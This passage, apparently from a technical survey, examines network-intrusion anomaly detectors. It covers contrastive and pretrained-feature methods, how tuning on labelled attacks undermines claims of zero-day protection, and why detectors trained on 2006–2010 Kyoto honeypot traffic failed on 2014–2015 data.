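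The method has $K$ small networks, $T_1$ to $T_K$, each of which produces an altered version $x_k=T_k(x)$ of the flow. An encoder turns the original and all the versions into points. The similarity of two items is $h(x,y)=\exp(\cos(x,y)/t)$, where $\cos(x,y)$ is the cosine of the angle between their points as seen from the origin. The score, whose average over the normal data is also the training loss, is

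$$s(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{l\neq k}\frac{h(x_k,x_l)}{h(x_k,x)}\Bigr).$$

A low score requires each version to resemble the original more than it resembles the other versions.

The two requirements exclude two trivial solutions. If every transformation left the flow unchanged, all the similarities would be equal, and each of the $K$ terms would be $\log K$, whatever the flow. If each transformation replaced the flow with a constant, the versions would contain no information about it. Qiu and colleagues prove that neither solution minimises their loss, whereas two common alternative losses each allow one of them. The problem resembles collapse in Deep SVDD, and the proof is similarly limited. It rules out only these two extremes, so the encoder and the transformations can still ignore individual features.

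The networks learn ways of altering a normal flow that keep it recognisable. Because the score depends only on angles, it mostly reflects the proportions between features. If all the networks use ReLU units without bias terms, multiplying every feature of a flow by 50 also multiplies every point by 50 and leaves the angles unchanged. The attack at (100,100) would then have the same score as the normal flow at (2,2). With bias terms, the two scores would differ, but the score would usually still level off as the feature values were scaled up.

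A harmless change in proportions is more likely to raise the score. For example, if a company's traffic consists mostly of downloads, video calls would change the proportions because they send about as much data as they receive. Operators would find it hard to predict which changes will matter most, because learned transformations, unlike rotations, have no obvious meaning to check.

### Do self-supervised features transfer better?

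The argument for self-supervised features is that a model must learn how network traffic works in general to fill in or match parts of a flow, and that this knowledge should remain useful when a particular network changes. The argument also assumes that attacks break the general rules the model learns.

The first premise is doubtful because patterns specific to one network also help with the task. A model can learn that a properly closed connection has packets in both directions, which is true on every network, but it can also learn the typical size of a message to one company's mail server. Both kinds of knowledge reduce the training loss equally. The last premise fails for many attacks, such as a login with a stolen password, which follows every rule of the protocol.

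There is good evidence that self-supervised training helps with images and text, where neighbouring pixels or words give the task a natural structure. The evidence for tables is mixed. Qiu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on medical and network-security tables, but they did not test whether this advantage holds when the data drift.

Mai, Davies and Griffin (2023), in *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection*, trained networks on nine self-supervised tasks across 26 datasets. They then discarded the tasks' own scores and gave the learned features to simpler detectors, including the nearest-neighbour method, which measures an item's distance to the closest training items. With this method, none of the nine tasks produced features that worked better overall than the original data.

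One dataset uses three features to describe 567,469 web connections, of which 2,211 are attacks. The simple detectors had AUROCs between 87.9% and 100% on the original features. The nearest-neighbour AUROC was only 71.8% on features from a network that had learned to recognise rotations of the data. Yet a classifier trained on labelled attacks still reached 99% with the same features, so the network had kept the relevant information. Mai and colleagues conclude that the network had added many irrelevant directions, which obscured the informative distances. Across the datasets, performance improved when they removed the 10% of directions with the *most* variance. This agrees with the evidence that directions with little variance are useful for detection, and it means that a poor result may be due to the anomaly score rather than the features.

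Self-supervised features helped with some artificial anomalies. Contrastive tasks, which train a network to match altered versions of the same item, were better for finding items slightly outside their local group. Recognising rotations or hidden features helped when the anomalies broke the usual relations between features. But Mai and colleagues split the normal data at random, so they did not test whether the features withstand drift. They also added noise columns and removed values before training, so the networks learned from data with the same faults as the test data.

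More direct evidence comes from the Kyoto recording, where Deep SVDD, internal contrastive learning and the masked-feature model all had AUROCs below 50% on traffic from 2014 and 2015. *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) proposes recentring each new batch of data inside the network to fix this.

### Pretrained traffic models

All these detectors learn from one network's normal traffic. A larger model pretrained on a wide range of traffic might have more general features. Fürst, Levi and Steindl (2026) tested this in *NetVAD* with netFound, a self-supervised traffic model with about 781 million weights. They kept its weights fixed and trained a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to its codes, on normal traffic only.

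NetVAD's autoencoder tries to rebuild embeddings from netFound rather than the flow record. netFound's first layer converts a flow's packets into these embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and its later layers process them further. The autoencoder compresses the processed version and tries to rebuild the original embeddings from it. The anomaly score is the mean squared error between the original and rebuilt embeddings.

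Fürst and colleagues remove addresses, ports, timestamps and the packets' contents before the model processes a flow. In many test datasets, all the attacks come from a few dedicated machines, so a detector could learn to recognise those machines instead of the attacks. They cite a one-class SVM that had an F1 score of 91% on ToN-IoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, but relied heavily on such identifiers. Removing them should also make a detector less dependent on one network. But without addresses, the detector can't tell whether a large upload is going to a familiar server or to one that the network has never contacted.

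NetVAD detected 96.2% of attack flows on ToN-IoT, with a false-alarm rate of 5.0%, but only 53.8% on a second dataset, IoT-23. It caught 99.5% of the flows from one botnet but only 3.4% of port scans, in which an attacker sends single packets to find out which services a machine offers. The autoencoder rebuilds these flows easily because they are so simple, much as the image autoencoder rebuilt plain grey pictures.

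These detection rates depend on labelled attacks. Fürst and colleagues used 1,287 normal and 2,000 attack flows to choose the threshold with the best F1 score and at most 5% false alarms. For defenders who have no labels, they suggest setting the threshold at a percentile of the errors on normal flows. A false-alarm rate of 5% is far too high for most networks. The reported precision of 99.9% on ToN-IoT is possible only because about 98% of the test flows are attacks. If one flow in 10,000 were an attack, precision at a 5% false-alarm rate would be about 0.2%.

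Pretraining appears to help a lot. On ToN-IoT, the F1 score averaged over attack types was 95.9% with the pretrained model, but only 19.0% when Fürst and colleagues trained the whole system from scratch. On IoT-23, the pretrained version scored 47.6% and the other 16.7%. But a system with about a billion weights is hard to train on one dataset, so the version trained from scratch is a weak baseline. An isolation forest, a much simpler detector built from random decision trees, reached 88.9% on ToN-IoT using the flow features directly. Switching to netFound's learned features lowered its score to 54.0% but raised a one-class SVM's from 45.8% to 61.2%. As in the experiments by Mai and colleagues, how useful the features are depends on the detector.

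None of these tests involves a real change of time or place. Fürst and colleagues split each dataset into training, threshold-setting and test parts, and trained and tuned a separate autoencoder on each. The same fixed netFound features were useful on both datasets, which is modest evidence that such features carry over between networks. But each autoencoder learned what normal traffic looks like from its own dataset. To find out whether what it learned also carries over, they would have to train it on one network and test it on another, or on the same network a few years later.

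## Does training only on normal data protect against new attack types?

Defenders train detectors on normal traffic partly because attackers keep changing their methods. Han and colleagues go as far as to call such detectors "immune" to changes in abnormal behaviour. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, likewise describe them as equally able, in theory, to detect known attacks and new ones. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

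1. Training uses no attacks.
2. The score function therefore does not depend on which attacks were known at the time.
3. New attack types therefore do no harm.

Training only on normal data does not guarantee protection against new attack types, because a score function that never changes can still miss a new attack. Detectors trained this way also often depend on known attacks, because designers use those attacks to tune them.

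### One score function, two attack types

The detection rate is the probability that an attack scores above the threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{detection rate} = \int_{s(x)>\tau} P(x \mid \text{attack})\,dx.$$

The premises concern only the score function $s$. The detection rate also depends on $P(x \mid \text{attack})$, which changes whenever attackers change their methods.

A simple example is a detector that looks only at the size of each request to a web server, in kilobytes. The sizes of normal requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The score is the number of standard deviations from the mean, and a threshold of 3.29 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The detector therefore flags requests larger than about 3.6 kilobytes or smaller than about 0.4.

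| Attack type | Mean kilobytes sent | Standard deviation | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: uploading a malicious program | 10 | 2 | 99.9% |
| New: typing database commands into a web form | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.1% |

If the new type grows to half of all attacks, the overall detection rate falls to about 50%. The false-alarm rate stays at 0.1%, so the defender sees no sign of the drop. New attacks may have contributed to the AUROCs below 50% on the later Kyoto traffic, although normal traffic also changed.

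Han and colleagues acknowledge in their recommendations to operators that "the model performance indeed relies on the detection of anomalies". They also argue that a detector that copes with normality shift has in theory solved changes in attacks too, because abnormality is simply the opposite of normality. That argument fails when attacks produce data that looks normal. In their test on logs from a supercomputer, a single update with OWAD reduced false alarms two periods later from 6,585 to 2,519, but missed anomalies fell only from 39 to 35.

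Training only on normal data does prevent one kind of failure, in which a classifier learns to treat everything unlike the known attacks as normal. Wilkie and colleagues left Heartbleed out of the training data. This attack uses a flaw in encryption software to read a server's memory. An ordinary neural-network classifier trained on other attacks had an AUROC of 7% on Heartbleed, so it rated the attack as more normal than almost all normal traffic. An autoencoder trained on normal flows had an AUROC of 99.5%.

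### How known attacks enter through tuning

Known attacks can shape a detector before training starts. Rimmer and colleagues point out that designers need to understand the anomalies they are looking for to choose features that separate them from normal traffic. One failed login is harmless, for example, but hundreds in a row suggest someone is guessing passwords. A designer who knows this will include a count of recent connections from the same source. The detector may then detect password guessing well even though its training data contain none.

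Labelled attacks often influence a detector more directly, when designers use them to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the number of layers. In *Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection*, Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues trained autoencoders on 50,000 normal flows from CIC-IDS2017 and compared them on a validation set of 60,000 normal flows and 166,966 attack flows. An automated search varied the rescaling method, the number and width of the layers, and other settings, and they kept the autoencoder with the highest AUROC. They reported the detection rate and precision at the threshold with the best F1 score, and choosing that threshold also requires labelled attacks.

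The search chose a neural network with five hidden layers, the narrowest with 51 units for 67 input features. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a similar dataset from a larger computer network, it chose nine hidden layers, the narrowest with 13 units, and a different rescaling method. Normal traffic also differs between the datasets, so the attacks may explain only part of the difference in these choices. But in both cases the final score function depends on the attacks in the validation set, contrary to the second premise.

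Such a search favours the most common attacks, because the AUROC on a mixture of attacks is the average of the AUROCs on each type, weighted by how common that type is. Results from Wilkie and colleagues for two kinds of autoencoder, DAE-LR and DUAD, show how this can affect the choice. The first two rows are their measurements, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Attacks in the validation set | AUROC of DAE-LR | AUROC of DUAD |
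|---|---|---|
| Floods from many machines only | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Botnet traffic only | 72.0% | 88.9% |
| 95% floods, 5% botnet traffic | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| 50% floods, 50% botnet traffic | 85.9% | 93.8% |

A designer whose validation attacks were 95% floods would choose DAE-LR by a small margin. If botnet traffic later grew to half of all attacks, DAE-LR would be the much worse choice. In the CIC-IDS2017 data that Verkerken and colleagues used, floods and port scans make up 97% of the attack flows and botnet traffic only 0.35%, so botnets had almost no influence on the search. Verkerken and colleagues partly blame an unrepresentative mix of validation attacks for their detectors' poor results on a second network.

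A detector's performance can depend heavily on its settings. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites an experiment in which one autoencoder's performance varied 37-fold with its hyperparameters. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) removes anomalies from the training data but uses labels to choose settings, and acknowledges that the resulting detectors are "not truly unsupervised".

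Tuning also makes it harder to test a detector on new attacks. Verkerken and colleagues treat Heartbleed as a stand-in for an unknown attack, but they put 30% of the attack flows in the validation set and 70% in the test set, with the same mix of attack types in each, so about three of the 11 Heartbleed flows would have been in the validation set. Wilkie and colleagues also used known attacks to choose settings, but they kept Heartbleed and SQL injection out of both training and tuning.

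A detector can be tuned without anomalies. *Cross-Machine Anomaly Detection Leveraging Pre-trained Time-series Model* (2026) leaves known faults out of the validation set to avoid fitting the detector to particular kinds of failure. It chooses settings based on the highest tenth of the scores on the training data. However, the features came from datasets that included labelled faults.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) suggests how much tuning can inflate a detection system's results. Canale simulated the computer systems of a very large company and wrote ten of the 26 attack types only after tuning the detection rules. The complete system found 57% of attacks in fresh simulations, but only 17% of attacks of the ten later types. This is weak evidence about autoencoders, because the system combines hand-written rules, models of normal behaviour and a language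 model. The later attack types may also have been harder to detect.

### Detection rates by attack type

Verkerken and colleagues plotted their autoencoder's scores separately for floods, port scans, password guessing, web attacks, botnets and infiltration, in which an attacker works from a compromised machine inside the network. In the 2017 data, port scans were easy to detect and infiltration fairly easy. In the 2018 data, infiltration was harder to detect and grew from 36 flows to 129,786, while port scans disappeared. Although they trained and tuned a new autoencoder for the 2018 data, its AUROC was 92.0%, compared with 97.8% for the 2017 data. They attribute the drop to this change in the mix of attacks.

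The overall detection rate in 2017, also 97.8%, is weak evidence that the autoencoder detected the rarer attacks. Attacks other than floods and port scans make up only 3.2% of the attack flows, so the autoencoder could have missed two-thirds of them and still achieved the same overall rate. The threshold was also very low. About 74% of the test flows were attacks, so false alarms had little effect on F1. The reported precision of 94.6% implies a false-alarm rate of about 16%.

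Zaro tested an autoencoder and an isolation forest at a more realistic false-alarm rate, on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. Both detectors were trained only on normal flows, and their thresholds were set on other normal flows with a target of 1% false alarms. Neither step used any of the six attack families. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Attack family | Autoencoder: detection rate | Autoencoder: AUROC | Isolation forest: detection rate |
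|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service from one machine | 4.7% | 85.5% | 0.3% |
| Denial of service from many machines | 0.6% | 95.9% | 0.0% |
| Port scans | 17.9% | 97.4% | 61.0% |
| Password guessing | 0.0% | 88.6% | 0.0% |
| Botnet | 4.5% | 78.0% | 1.7% |
| Web attacks | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 4.6% | 90.1% | 10.5% |

The botnet and web-attack results are less certain because each run had only 221 and 32 test flows of these kinds.

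Most attacks raised no alarm despite the high AUROCs. On average, a flow in a flood from many machines scored higher than 95.9% of normal flows, but it had to score higher than 99% to raise an alarm, and almost none did. Zaro explains that normal traffic has a long tail of odd but harmless flows, and an attack has to be more unusual than nearly all of them. The much higher threshold is probably the main reason that Zaro's autoencoder detected a much smaller share of attacks than the one Verkerken and colleagues tested. The corrected labels in Zaro's dataset and the different autoencoder designs may also have contributed.

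Password guessing is a particularly clear failure. Zaro's features describe individual flows and don't count recent connections, so the detectors could not directly detect a long series of login attempts. Yet a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, caught nearly all attacks when its training data included examples of every attack family. Password-guessing flows therefore differ from normal ones even in these features, but they aren't unusual enough for a detector trained only on normal traffic to flag them. The random split somewhat inflates the classifier's result, but hardly enough to explain a difference between nearly 100% and zero.

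Zaro also withheld one attack family at a time from classifiers trained on the other five. On average, the random forest caught 76% of flows from the withheld family and the weakest neural network caught 23%, both well above the autoencoder's 4.6%. Much of the neural networks' apparent advantage comes from one family, floods sent by many machines, which resemble the single-machine floods still in their training data. Excluding that family from the average, the two neural networks caught 11% and 7%, compared with 13% for the isolation forest and 5% for the autoencoder. The classifiers were also unreliable. For example, the random forest caught over 80% of port scans in two runs but only about a quarter in the other three.

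Test results depend heavily on which attack the researcher withholds. The autoencoder that Wilkie and colleagues tested had a false-alarm rate of 2.3% when set to catch 95% of Heartbleed flows, but 35% when set to catch the same share of SQL injection flows. For Deep SVDD, the rates were 9.5% and 60%. The original recording has only 11 Heartbleed flows and 21 SQL injection flows, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. But either detector would look far better in a test that used only Heartbleed than in one that used only SQL injection.

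Training on known attacks can improve the detection of new ones. Wilkie and colleagues propose a network, CLAD, that learns to place normal flows close together and known attacks far from them. It scores each flow only by its distance from the centre of the normal flows. CLAD caught 95% of Heartbleed flows at a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, and 95% of SQL injection flows at 0.3%. Its training data included other web attacks, which may have helped it detect SQL injection, but it included no attack that closely related to Heartbleed.

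The same kind of attack can be easy to detect on one network and hard to detect on another. Port scans were the easiest attack family for both of Zaro's detectors, but NetVAD detected only 3.4% of them on IoT-23.

### Unusual attacks, ordinary-looking attacks and disguises

An attack is new if the defender has not met it before, but it raises an alarm only if its features are unusual. The overlap between attacks and normal traffic sets a limit on detection. If $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $A$ any set of possible flows, then

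$$d - f \le \max_A\,\bigl[P(A \mid \text{attack}) - P(A \mid \text{normal})\bigr].$$

The right-hand side, called the total variation distance, is 1 if attacks and normal traffic never overlap and 0 if they have identical distributions. If the distance is 0.05 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, no detector that uses these features can catch more than 6% of the attacks, whatever data it was trained on.

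A detector trained only on normal data can in principle catch a new attack that looks unusual, such as a flow with a combination of values not found in any normal flow. Its features must record the unusual property, and its score must respond to it. The score may not respond, as with the autoencoder that perfectly rebuilt an attack far from the normal data. Common benchmarks may contain too many anomalies that are easy to detect because they look unusual. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* tests a simple rule that counts how many of an item's features fall outside the middle 90% of the training values. The rule came second among five detectors on a large collection of datasets, slightly ahead of Deep SVDD. But it can't detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, where no single feature is extreme.

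Other new attacks resemble normal traffic by accident. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) reviews 20 years of incidents and finds that zero-day attacks exploited undisclosed software flaws rather than behaving in new ways. A malicious request may have an ordinary size and duration, and a flow record doesn't include the request's contents. Rimmer and colleagues cite measurements in which attacks were, on average, further than normal flows from the bulk of the data, but the two distributions overlapped strongly.

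If such an attack has the same features as normal traffic, the detector flags it no more often than it flags normal traffic. More normal training data would not help, but new features might, such as a count of failed logins. If the attack differs from normal traffic but stays within the normal range, as password guessing did in Zaro's test, labelled examples of it can help too, though by then the attack is no longer new. A defender may also catch the intruder later, because someone who enters through an unknown flaw may go on to scan the network or copy large files. A detector that already responds to this behaviour doesn't need to recognise the flaw.

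An attacker may also deliberately imitate normal traffic. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* describes intrusions as anomalies that their creators disguise to look normal in isolation, so they often stand out only when compared with closely similar items. Successful imitation brings the total variation distance towards zero, and an alarm is then almost no evidence that a flow is an attack. A detector trained on normal data can catch such an attacker only if the attack requires an action that the detector's features record as unusual, such as contacting a server that the compromised account has never used. Good results against past attacks are weak evidence that the detector will catch new ones, because the attacker can adapt to whatever it measures.

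## Detectors trained on 2006–2010 traffic and tested on later years

The Kyoto-2006+ dataset covers traffic from November 2006 to December 2015. On traffic from the last two years, most detectors trained on the early years rated attacks as more normal than normal traffic. Dragoi and colleagues attribute this to a change in the services the network carried, while Li and colleagues attribute it to attackers who imitate normal traffic.

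### Traffic to decoy machines

The recording comes from 348 honeypots in five subnetworks at Kyoto University. A honeypot is a real or virtual decoy machine that looks like an ordinary computer and may run software with known flaws. It never requests a connection, so almost all the traffic that reaches it is unsolicited, and the dataset counts that traffic as attacks.

To get normal traffic, the makers added another machine, which ran a mail server and a DNS service for a single domain, and labelled its traffic as normal. "Normal" in this dataset therefore means roughly "belonging to that server". Further labels for the malicious traffic came from an intrusion detection system, an antivirus product and a detector for shellcode (short programs that attackers inject to take over a machine). The makers labelled some other flows by the past behaviour of their source address and destination port.

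Attacks far outnumber normal flows in the Kyoto data. Dragoi and colleagues put the attack share at 89.5%. Tada, Kobayashi and colleagues, who made the ten-year version, report 645 million attack flows and 161 million normal ones in *Generating Kyoto 2016 Dataset for NIDS evaluation* (2017), an attack share of 80%. Both sources give a total of 806 million flows, and it is unclear why their attack shares differ.

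Each flow has 14 features, five that describe the connection itself and nine that describe recent connections, such as the number made to the same machine in the past two seconds.

### Results on three periods

Dragoi and colleagues built the AnoShift benchmark from these data. Its training set has 25,000 normal flows for each month from 2006 to 2010. It has one test set for each period in the table, and these sets keep each year's ratio of attacks to normal flows. The score for a period is the average of its yearly AUROCs. Dragoi and colleagues trained each detector three times, with one basic configuration.

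| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 92.7% | 87.0% | 34.5% |
| Autoencoder | 81.0% | 44.1% | 20.0% |
| Masked-feature model | 84.5% | 86.1% | 28.2% |
| Internal contrastive learning | 84.9% | 52.3% | 22.5% |
| LUNAR (neural network using distances to neighbours) | 85.8% | 49.0% | 28.2% |
| SO-GAAL (trained against artificial anomalies) | 50.5% | 54.6% | 49.4% |
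| Local outlier factor | 91.5% | 79.3% | 35.0% |
| Isolation forest | 86.1% | 75.3% | 27.2% |
| One-class SVM | 76.9% | 71.4% | 49.6% |
| ECOD | 84.8% | 44.9% | 49.2% |
| COPOD | 85.6% | 54.2% | 50.4% |

COPOD has the best score on the last two years, 50.4%, which is about what random scoring would give. Like ECOD, it is a simple method that scores items by how extreme their feature values are. The autoencoder does worst, ranking the normal flow as more unusual than the attack in four out of five pairs.

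Binning causes part of the drop in AUROC. With the original durations and byte counts, the autoencoder's AUROC on 2014 and 2015 is 30.8% instead of 20.0%. On the same unbinned data, the isolation forest reaches 94.4% on the training years and 95.1% on 2011 to 2013, better than any detector in the table, and then falls to 32.8% on 2014 and 2015. Binning can therefore change which detector looks best, but both detectors fail in 2014 and 2015 even without it.

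ECOD and COPOD reach 60.8% and 60.1% on the last years without binning. But Li and colleagues point out that both methods model the whole test set before scoring it, so they are not fixed detectors in the sense that matters to a defender.

Dragoi and colleagues also trained six classifiers on labelled attacks and normal flows, but these performed poorly on the last years too. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had an AUROC of 99.8% on the training years, 98.6% on 2011 to 2013 and 38.7% on 2014 to 2015. The last score means that it ranked normal flows as more suspicious than attacks more often than not. Only a support vector machine stayed above chance on 2014 to 2015, at 55.9%.

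### The attack rate is not to blame

Anomalies are supposed to be rare, but they are the majority in these test sets, which might explain the results. Li and colleagues reran ten fixed detectors on test sets with 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% attacks. The table gives AUROCs for 2014 and 2015.

| Detector | Original ratio | 1% attacks | 20% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 34.5% | 34.6% | 34.7% |
| Autoencoder | 20.0% | 18.6% | 18.7% |
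| Masked-feature model | 28.2% | 28.6% | 28.7% |
| Internal contrastive learning | 22.5% | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| Isolation forest | 27.2% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| One-class SVM | 49.6% | 49.6% | 49.5% |
| Learned transformations | not tested | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | not tested | 45.0% | 45.2% |

As the attack rate varied from 1% to 20%, no detector's score changed by more than 0.3 percentage points. This is expected, because a fixed detector's AUROC doesn't depend on the attack rate. The rerun is more useful as a replication. A different team retrained the detectors and got scores within four points of the originals on the last years, but the replication isn't fully independent because the team used the same recording and preprocessing.

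The attack rate does affect another measure that Dragoi and colleagues report, AUPRC with normal flows as the positive class. They take its steady decline as a sign that normal traffic was changing all along, but it also falls whenever normal flows become a smaller share of the data. Tada and colleagues counted 1.7 million attack flows in September 2012 and about 10 million a month from June 2013. If normal flows stayed at their ten-year average of roughly 1.5 million a month, their share fell from about 46% to 13%, and the AUPRC of a detector that scores at random would have fallen with it.

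The masked-feature model shows the same effect. From the training years to 2011–2013, its AUROC rose slightly, its AUPRC for attacks rose from 89.8% to 96.0%, and its AUPRC for normal flows fell from 74.6% to 58.9%. A growing share of attacks would produce this pattern even if the detector ranked flows as well as before.

### A sudden fall

The yearly scores show a sudden decline, which looks gradual when the years are grouped into three periods. On the full data, the masked-feature model's AUROC stayed between 82% and 91% in every year from 2006 to 2013. It then fell from 86.7% in 2013 to 24.1% in 2014, before rising to 38.8% in 2015. Using monthly results, Dragoi and colleagues place the sharp drop just before the start of 2014. Time since training can't by itself explain why the detector worked for three years after training, failed within months and then recovered slightly in its fifth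 year.

Their distance measurements look smoother. They applied optimal transport, the idea behind the Wasserstein distance, to samples of 5,000 flows per year. Normal flows generally moved further from the training years over time. Attacks from 2014 and 2015 were close to normal flows from the training years. Together, these findings fit quite well with an inverted ranking, in which the detector rates new normal flows as more anomalous than new attacks.

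The distance between two clouds of data points is only a rough guide to a detector's scores, because it combines all the features, while a detector may respond strongly to some and ignore others. Han and colleagues found two sharp shifts in normal traffic, in 2011 and 2014, with slower change in between. The masked-feature model's AUROC rose from 85.0% in 2010 to 90.8% in 2011, even though normal traffic had shifted sharply.

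Some of the 2011 shift may reflect new equipment rather than a change in traffic. One example from Han and colleagues is an intrusion alert that never occurred before 2011 and then appeared in about 15% of flows. According to Tada and colleagues, the university replaced its intrusion detection system with another company's product in 2010, which may partly explain the new alert. The 14 features in AnoShift don't include these alerts. The 2014 collapse is also unlikely to come from the software that turns packets into flows, because Tada and colleagues processed all ten years with the same version.

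### Could a change in normal traffic do this alone?

Dragoi and colleagues suggest that one root cause was the rise in DNS from 4% to 37% of traffic between 2013 and 2014. Han and colleagues report a larger shift in UDP, the transport protocol that carries most DNS lookups. It accounted for about 1% of flows in 2006 to 2010, under 0.2% in 2011 to 2013, and over 85% in 2014 and 2015.

A short calculation shows how much damage such changes can do. Suppose that a share $m$ of the later normal flows is of a new kind, and that all other normal flows and all attacks get the same scores as before. If $u$ is the probability that an attack outscores one of the new normal flows, then

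$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{new}} = (1-m)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{old}} + m\,u.$$

The worst case is $u=0$, where every new normal flow looks more unusual than every attack. $m$ is about 34% if DNS rose from 4% to 37% of normal flows, and about 85% if UDP rose from 1% to 85%.

| Detector | AUROC, 2006–2010 | Lowest possible with the DNS change | Lowest possible with the UDP change | Measured, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
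| Deep SVDD | 92.7% | 61% | 14% | 34.5% |
| Autoencoder | 81.0% | 53% | 12% | 20.0% |
| Masked-feature model | 84.5% | 55% | 13% | 28.2% |

The DNS change is too small to push any of the three detectors below 50% by itself. The UDP change is large enough to explain the whole fall, but only if the new UDP flows score higher than about 76% of attacks under Deep SVDD and 91% under the autoencoder. Those shares are high but possible for traffic that was almost absent from the training data.

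This assumes that the UDP figure describes normal flows. Han and colleagues present it as an example of a shift in normal traffic, and comparing it with the DNS figure supports that. DNS lookups mostly use UDP, so the same flows could hardly be 4% DNS and under 0.2% UDP in 2013. The DNS figure probably covers all traffic and the UDP figure only normal traffic.

Normal traffic could change this much because it came from one server, where one new setting might be enough to switch the protocol of 85% of normal flows. On a company network with thousands of users, a switch that large would rarely happen within months.

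Tests on traffic from an earlier year also give direct evidence that new normal traffic can ruin a detector on this network. Tada and colleagues trained detectors on two months of data and tested them on the next two, repeating this twelve times between November 2006 and December 2008. A one-class SVM trained on January and February 2008 raised false alarms on 9.5% of normal flows in March and April. When they trained it on March and April and tested it on May and June, the false alarm rate was 54.0%. The detection rate fell only from 78.6% to 75.5%.

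They plotted the flows and found the attacks in nearly the same place in both periods, while the normal flows had spread out. They concluded that the test data contained kinds of normal flows absent from the training data. The false alarm rate of a random forest trained on labelled attacks also rose, from 1.5% to 36.0%. Even after this earlier change, attacks were still more likely than normal flows to raise an alarm at the threshold they used.

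### Did attackers imitate normal traffic?

Li and colleagues explain the inverted ranking differently. They write that attackers deliberately update their methods to resemble normal data and so get past firewalls. As further support, they cite a dataset of malicious programs, on which the fixed detectors also do worse than chance after the data shift. Malware writers do have reason to disguise their programs, but Li and colleagues don't test on either dataset whether the attacks moved towards the normal data or the normal data moved away.

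Attackers who hit the honeypots seem unlikely to have been deliberately imitating normal traffic. Nearly a third of the attack flows, about 200 million, went to the port for Windows file sharing, which automated worms often target. On 27 March 2015, a single address opened 17.6 million connections in three hours, spread evenly over 271 machines and 65,533 ports, which no attacker trying to blend in would do. Blending in would also require knowing what one particular mail and DNS server's traffic looked like.

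But attacks can resemble normal traffic by accident. The March 2015 flood amounted to only about six connections a second for each machine, so the feature that counts recent connections to the same machine would be around 12. If the connections also carried no data, they might get low scores for the same reason as the empty DNS attack in the sample records.

The attacks changed over the years. Tada and colleagues found that new types of intrusion alert kept appearing, including one for a flaw in the bash command shell that became known in 2014, and one for attacks that trick DNS servers into flooding a victim with replies. The DNS figures also suggest that the attacks changed. Normal flows make up only 10% to 20% of the recording. If that also holds for 2014, and DNS was 37% of all traffic, then DNS flows labelled as attacks made up at least 17% of all traffic, even if every normal flow was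 DNS. That would be more than a fifth of the attacks.

Dragoi and colleagues trained the masked-feature model on progressively longer periods, with 300,000 flows from each year, and adding more recent years made it worse. Trained on 2006 and 2007, it had an AUROC of 28.6% on 2014 and 49.0% on 2015. Trained on 2006 to 2010, it had 21.2% and 34.1%. A change in normal traffic alone is hard to accept as the explanation, because the additional years should then have helped or made no difference. Those years may have contained normal flows resembling the later attacks, so the model learned to accept both. That would agree with the distance measurements, but this is one model and the differences may partly be chance.

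A change in the normal server's traffic probably caused most of the drop in the detectors' performance. The change was large enough and came at the right time to explain the drop, and a similar change had already caused problems in 2008. Attacks that happened to look like old normal traffic probably lowered performance further. There is little evidence that attackers imitated that traffic deliberately.

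### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The published scores compare old attacks with old normal flows, and new attacks with new normal flows. Neither Dragoi and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report the two mixed comparisons, which would settle most of the dispute. A researcher could use an unchanged detector trained on 2006–2010 traffic to calculate the AUROC of new attacks against old normal flows and of old attacks against new normal flows.

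Suppose that the scores of old normal flows follow a bell curve with a mean of 0, the scores of old attacks follow one with a mean of 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| What changed | Old attacks, old normal flows | New attacks, new normal flows | New attacks, old normal flows | Old attacks, new normal flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scores rose by 3 | 92% | 24% | 92% | 24% |
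| Attack scores fell by 3 | 92% | 24% | 24% | 92% |
| Normal scores rose by 1.5 and attack scores fell by 1.5 | 92% | 24% | 64% | 64% |

The first two columns of results are identical in all three cases and the last two differ, so we can't tell from the published scores which case applies. In the bottom row, the ranking is inverted when new attacks are compared with new normal flows, but both mixed comparisons stay above 50%, so neither change alone would have inverted it.

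Huang and colleagues create a one-sided change artificially in other datasets. They cluster only the normal items and build a test set in which some normal items resemble the training data and others don't. The swap would do something similar with real changes, and it needs no new data.

The published AnoShift files also record each flow's protocol, so a researcher could leave out the UDP flows and recalculate the AUROC for 2014 and 2015. If it returned to about 80% or 90%, the change in traffic mix would be the main cause. Neither test could show what attackers intended. A low AUROC for new attacks against old normal flows would show that the attacks look normal to the detector, but attackers may have disguised them, or the resemblance may be a coincidence.

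### How far wrong labels could matter

All these scores depend on the labels, and most flows labeled as attacks triggered no alert. The intrusion detection system raised an alert on 23.4 million of the 645 million attack flows (3.6%), and the antivirus program on fewer than one in a thousand. Most of the rest were labeled as attacks on the assumption that anyone who contacts a honeypot is an attacker.

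That assumption is sometimes wrong. Tada and colleagues looked at the 100 Japanese addresses that sent the most traffic labelled malicious, and found that about 70 million flows came from Kyoto University's own addresses and were not attacks. They say that most of the supposed attacks from Japan came from badly configured network equipment. At least 11% of the attack labels are therefore wrong.

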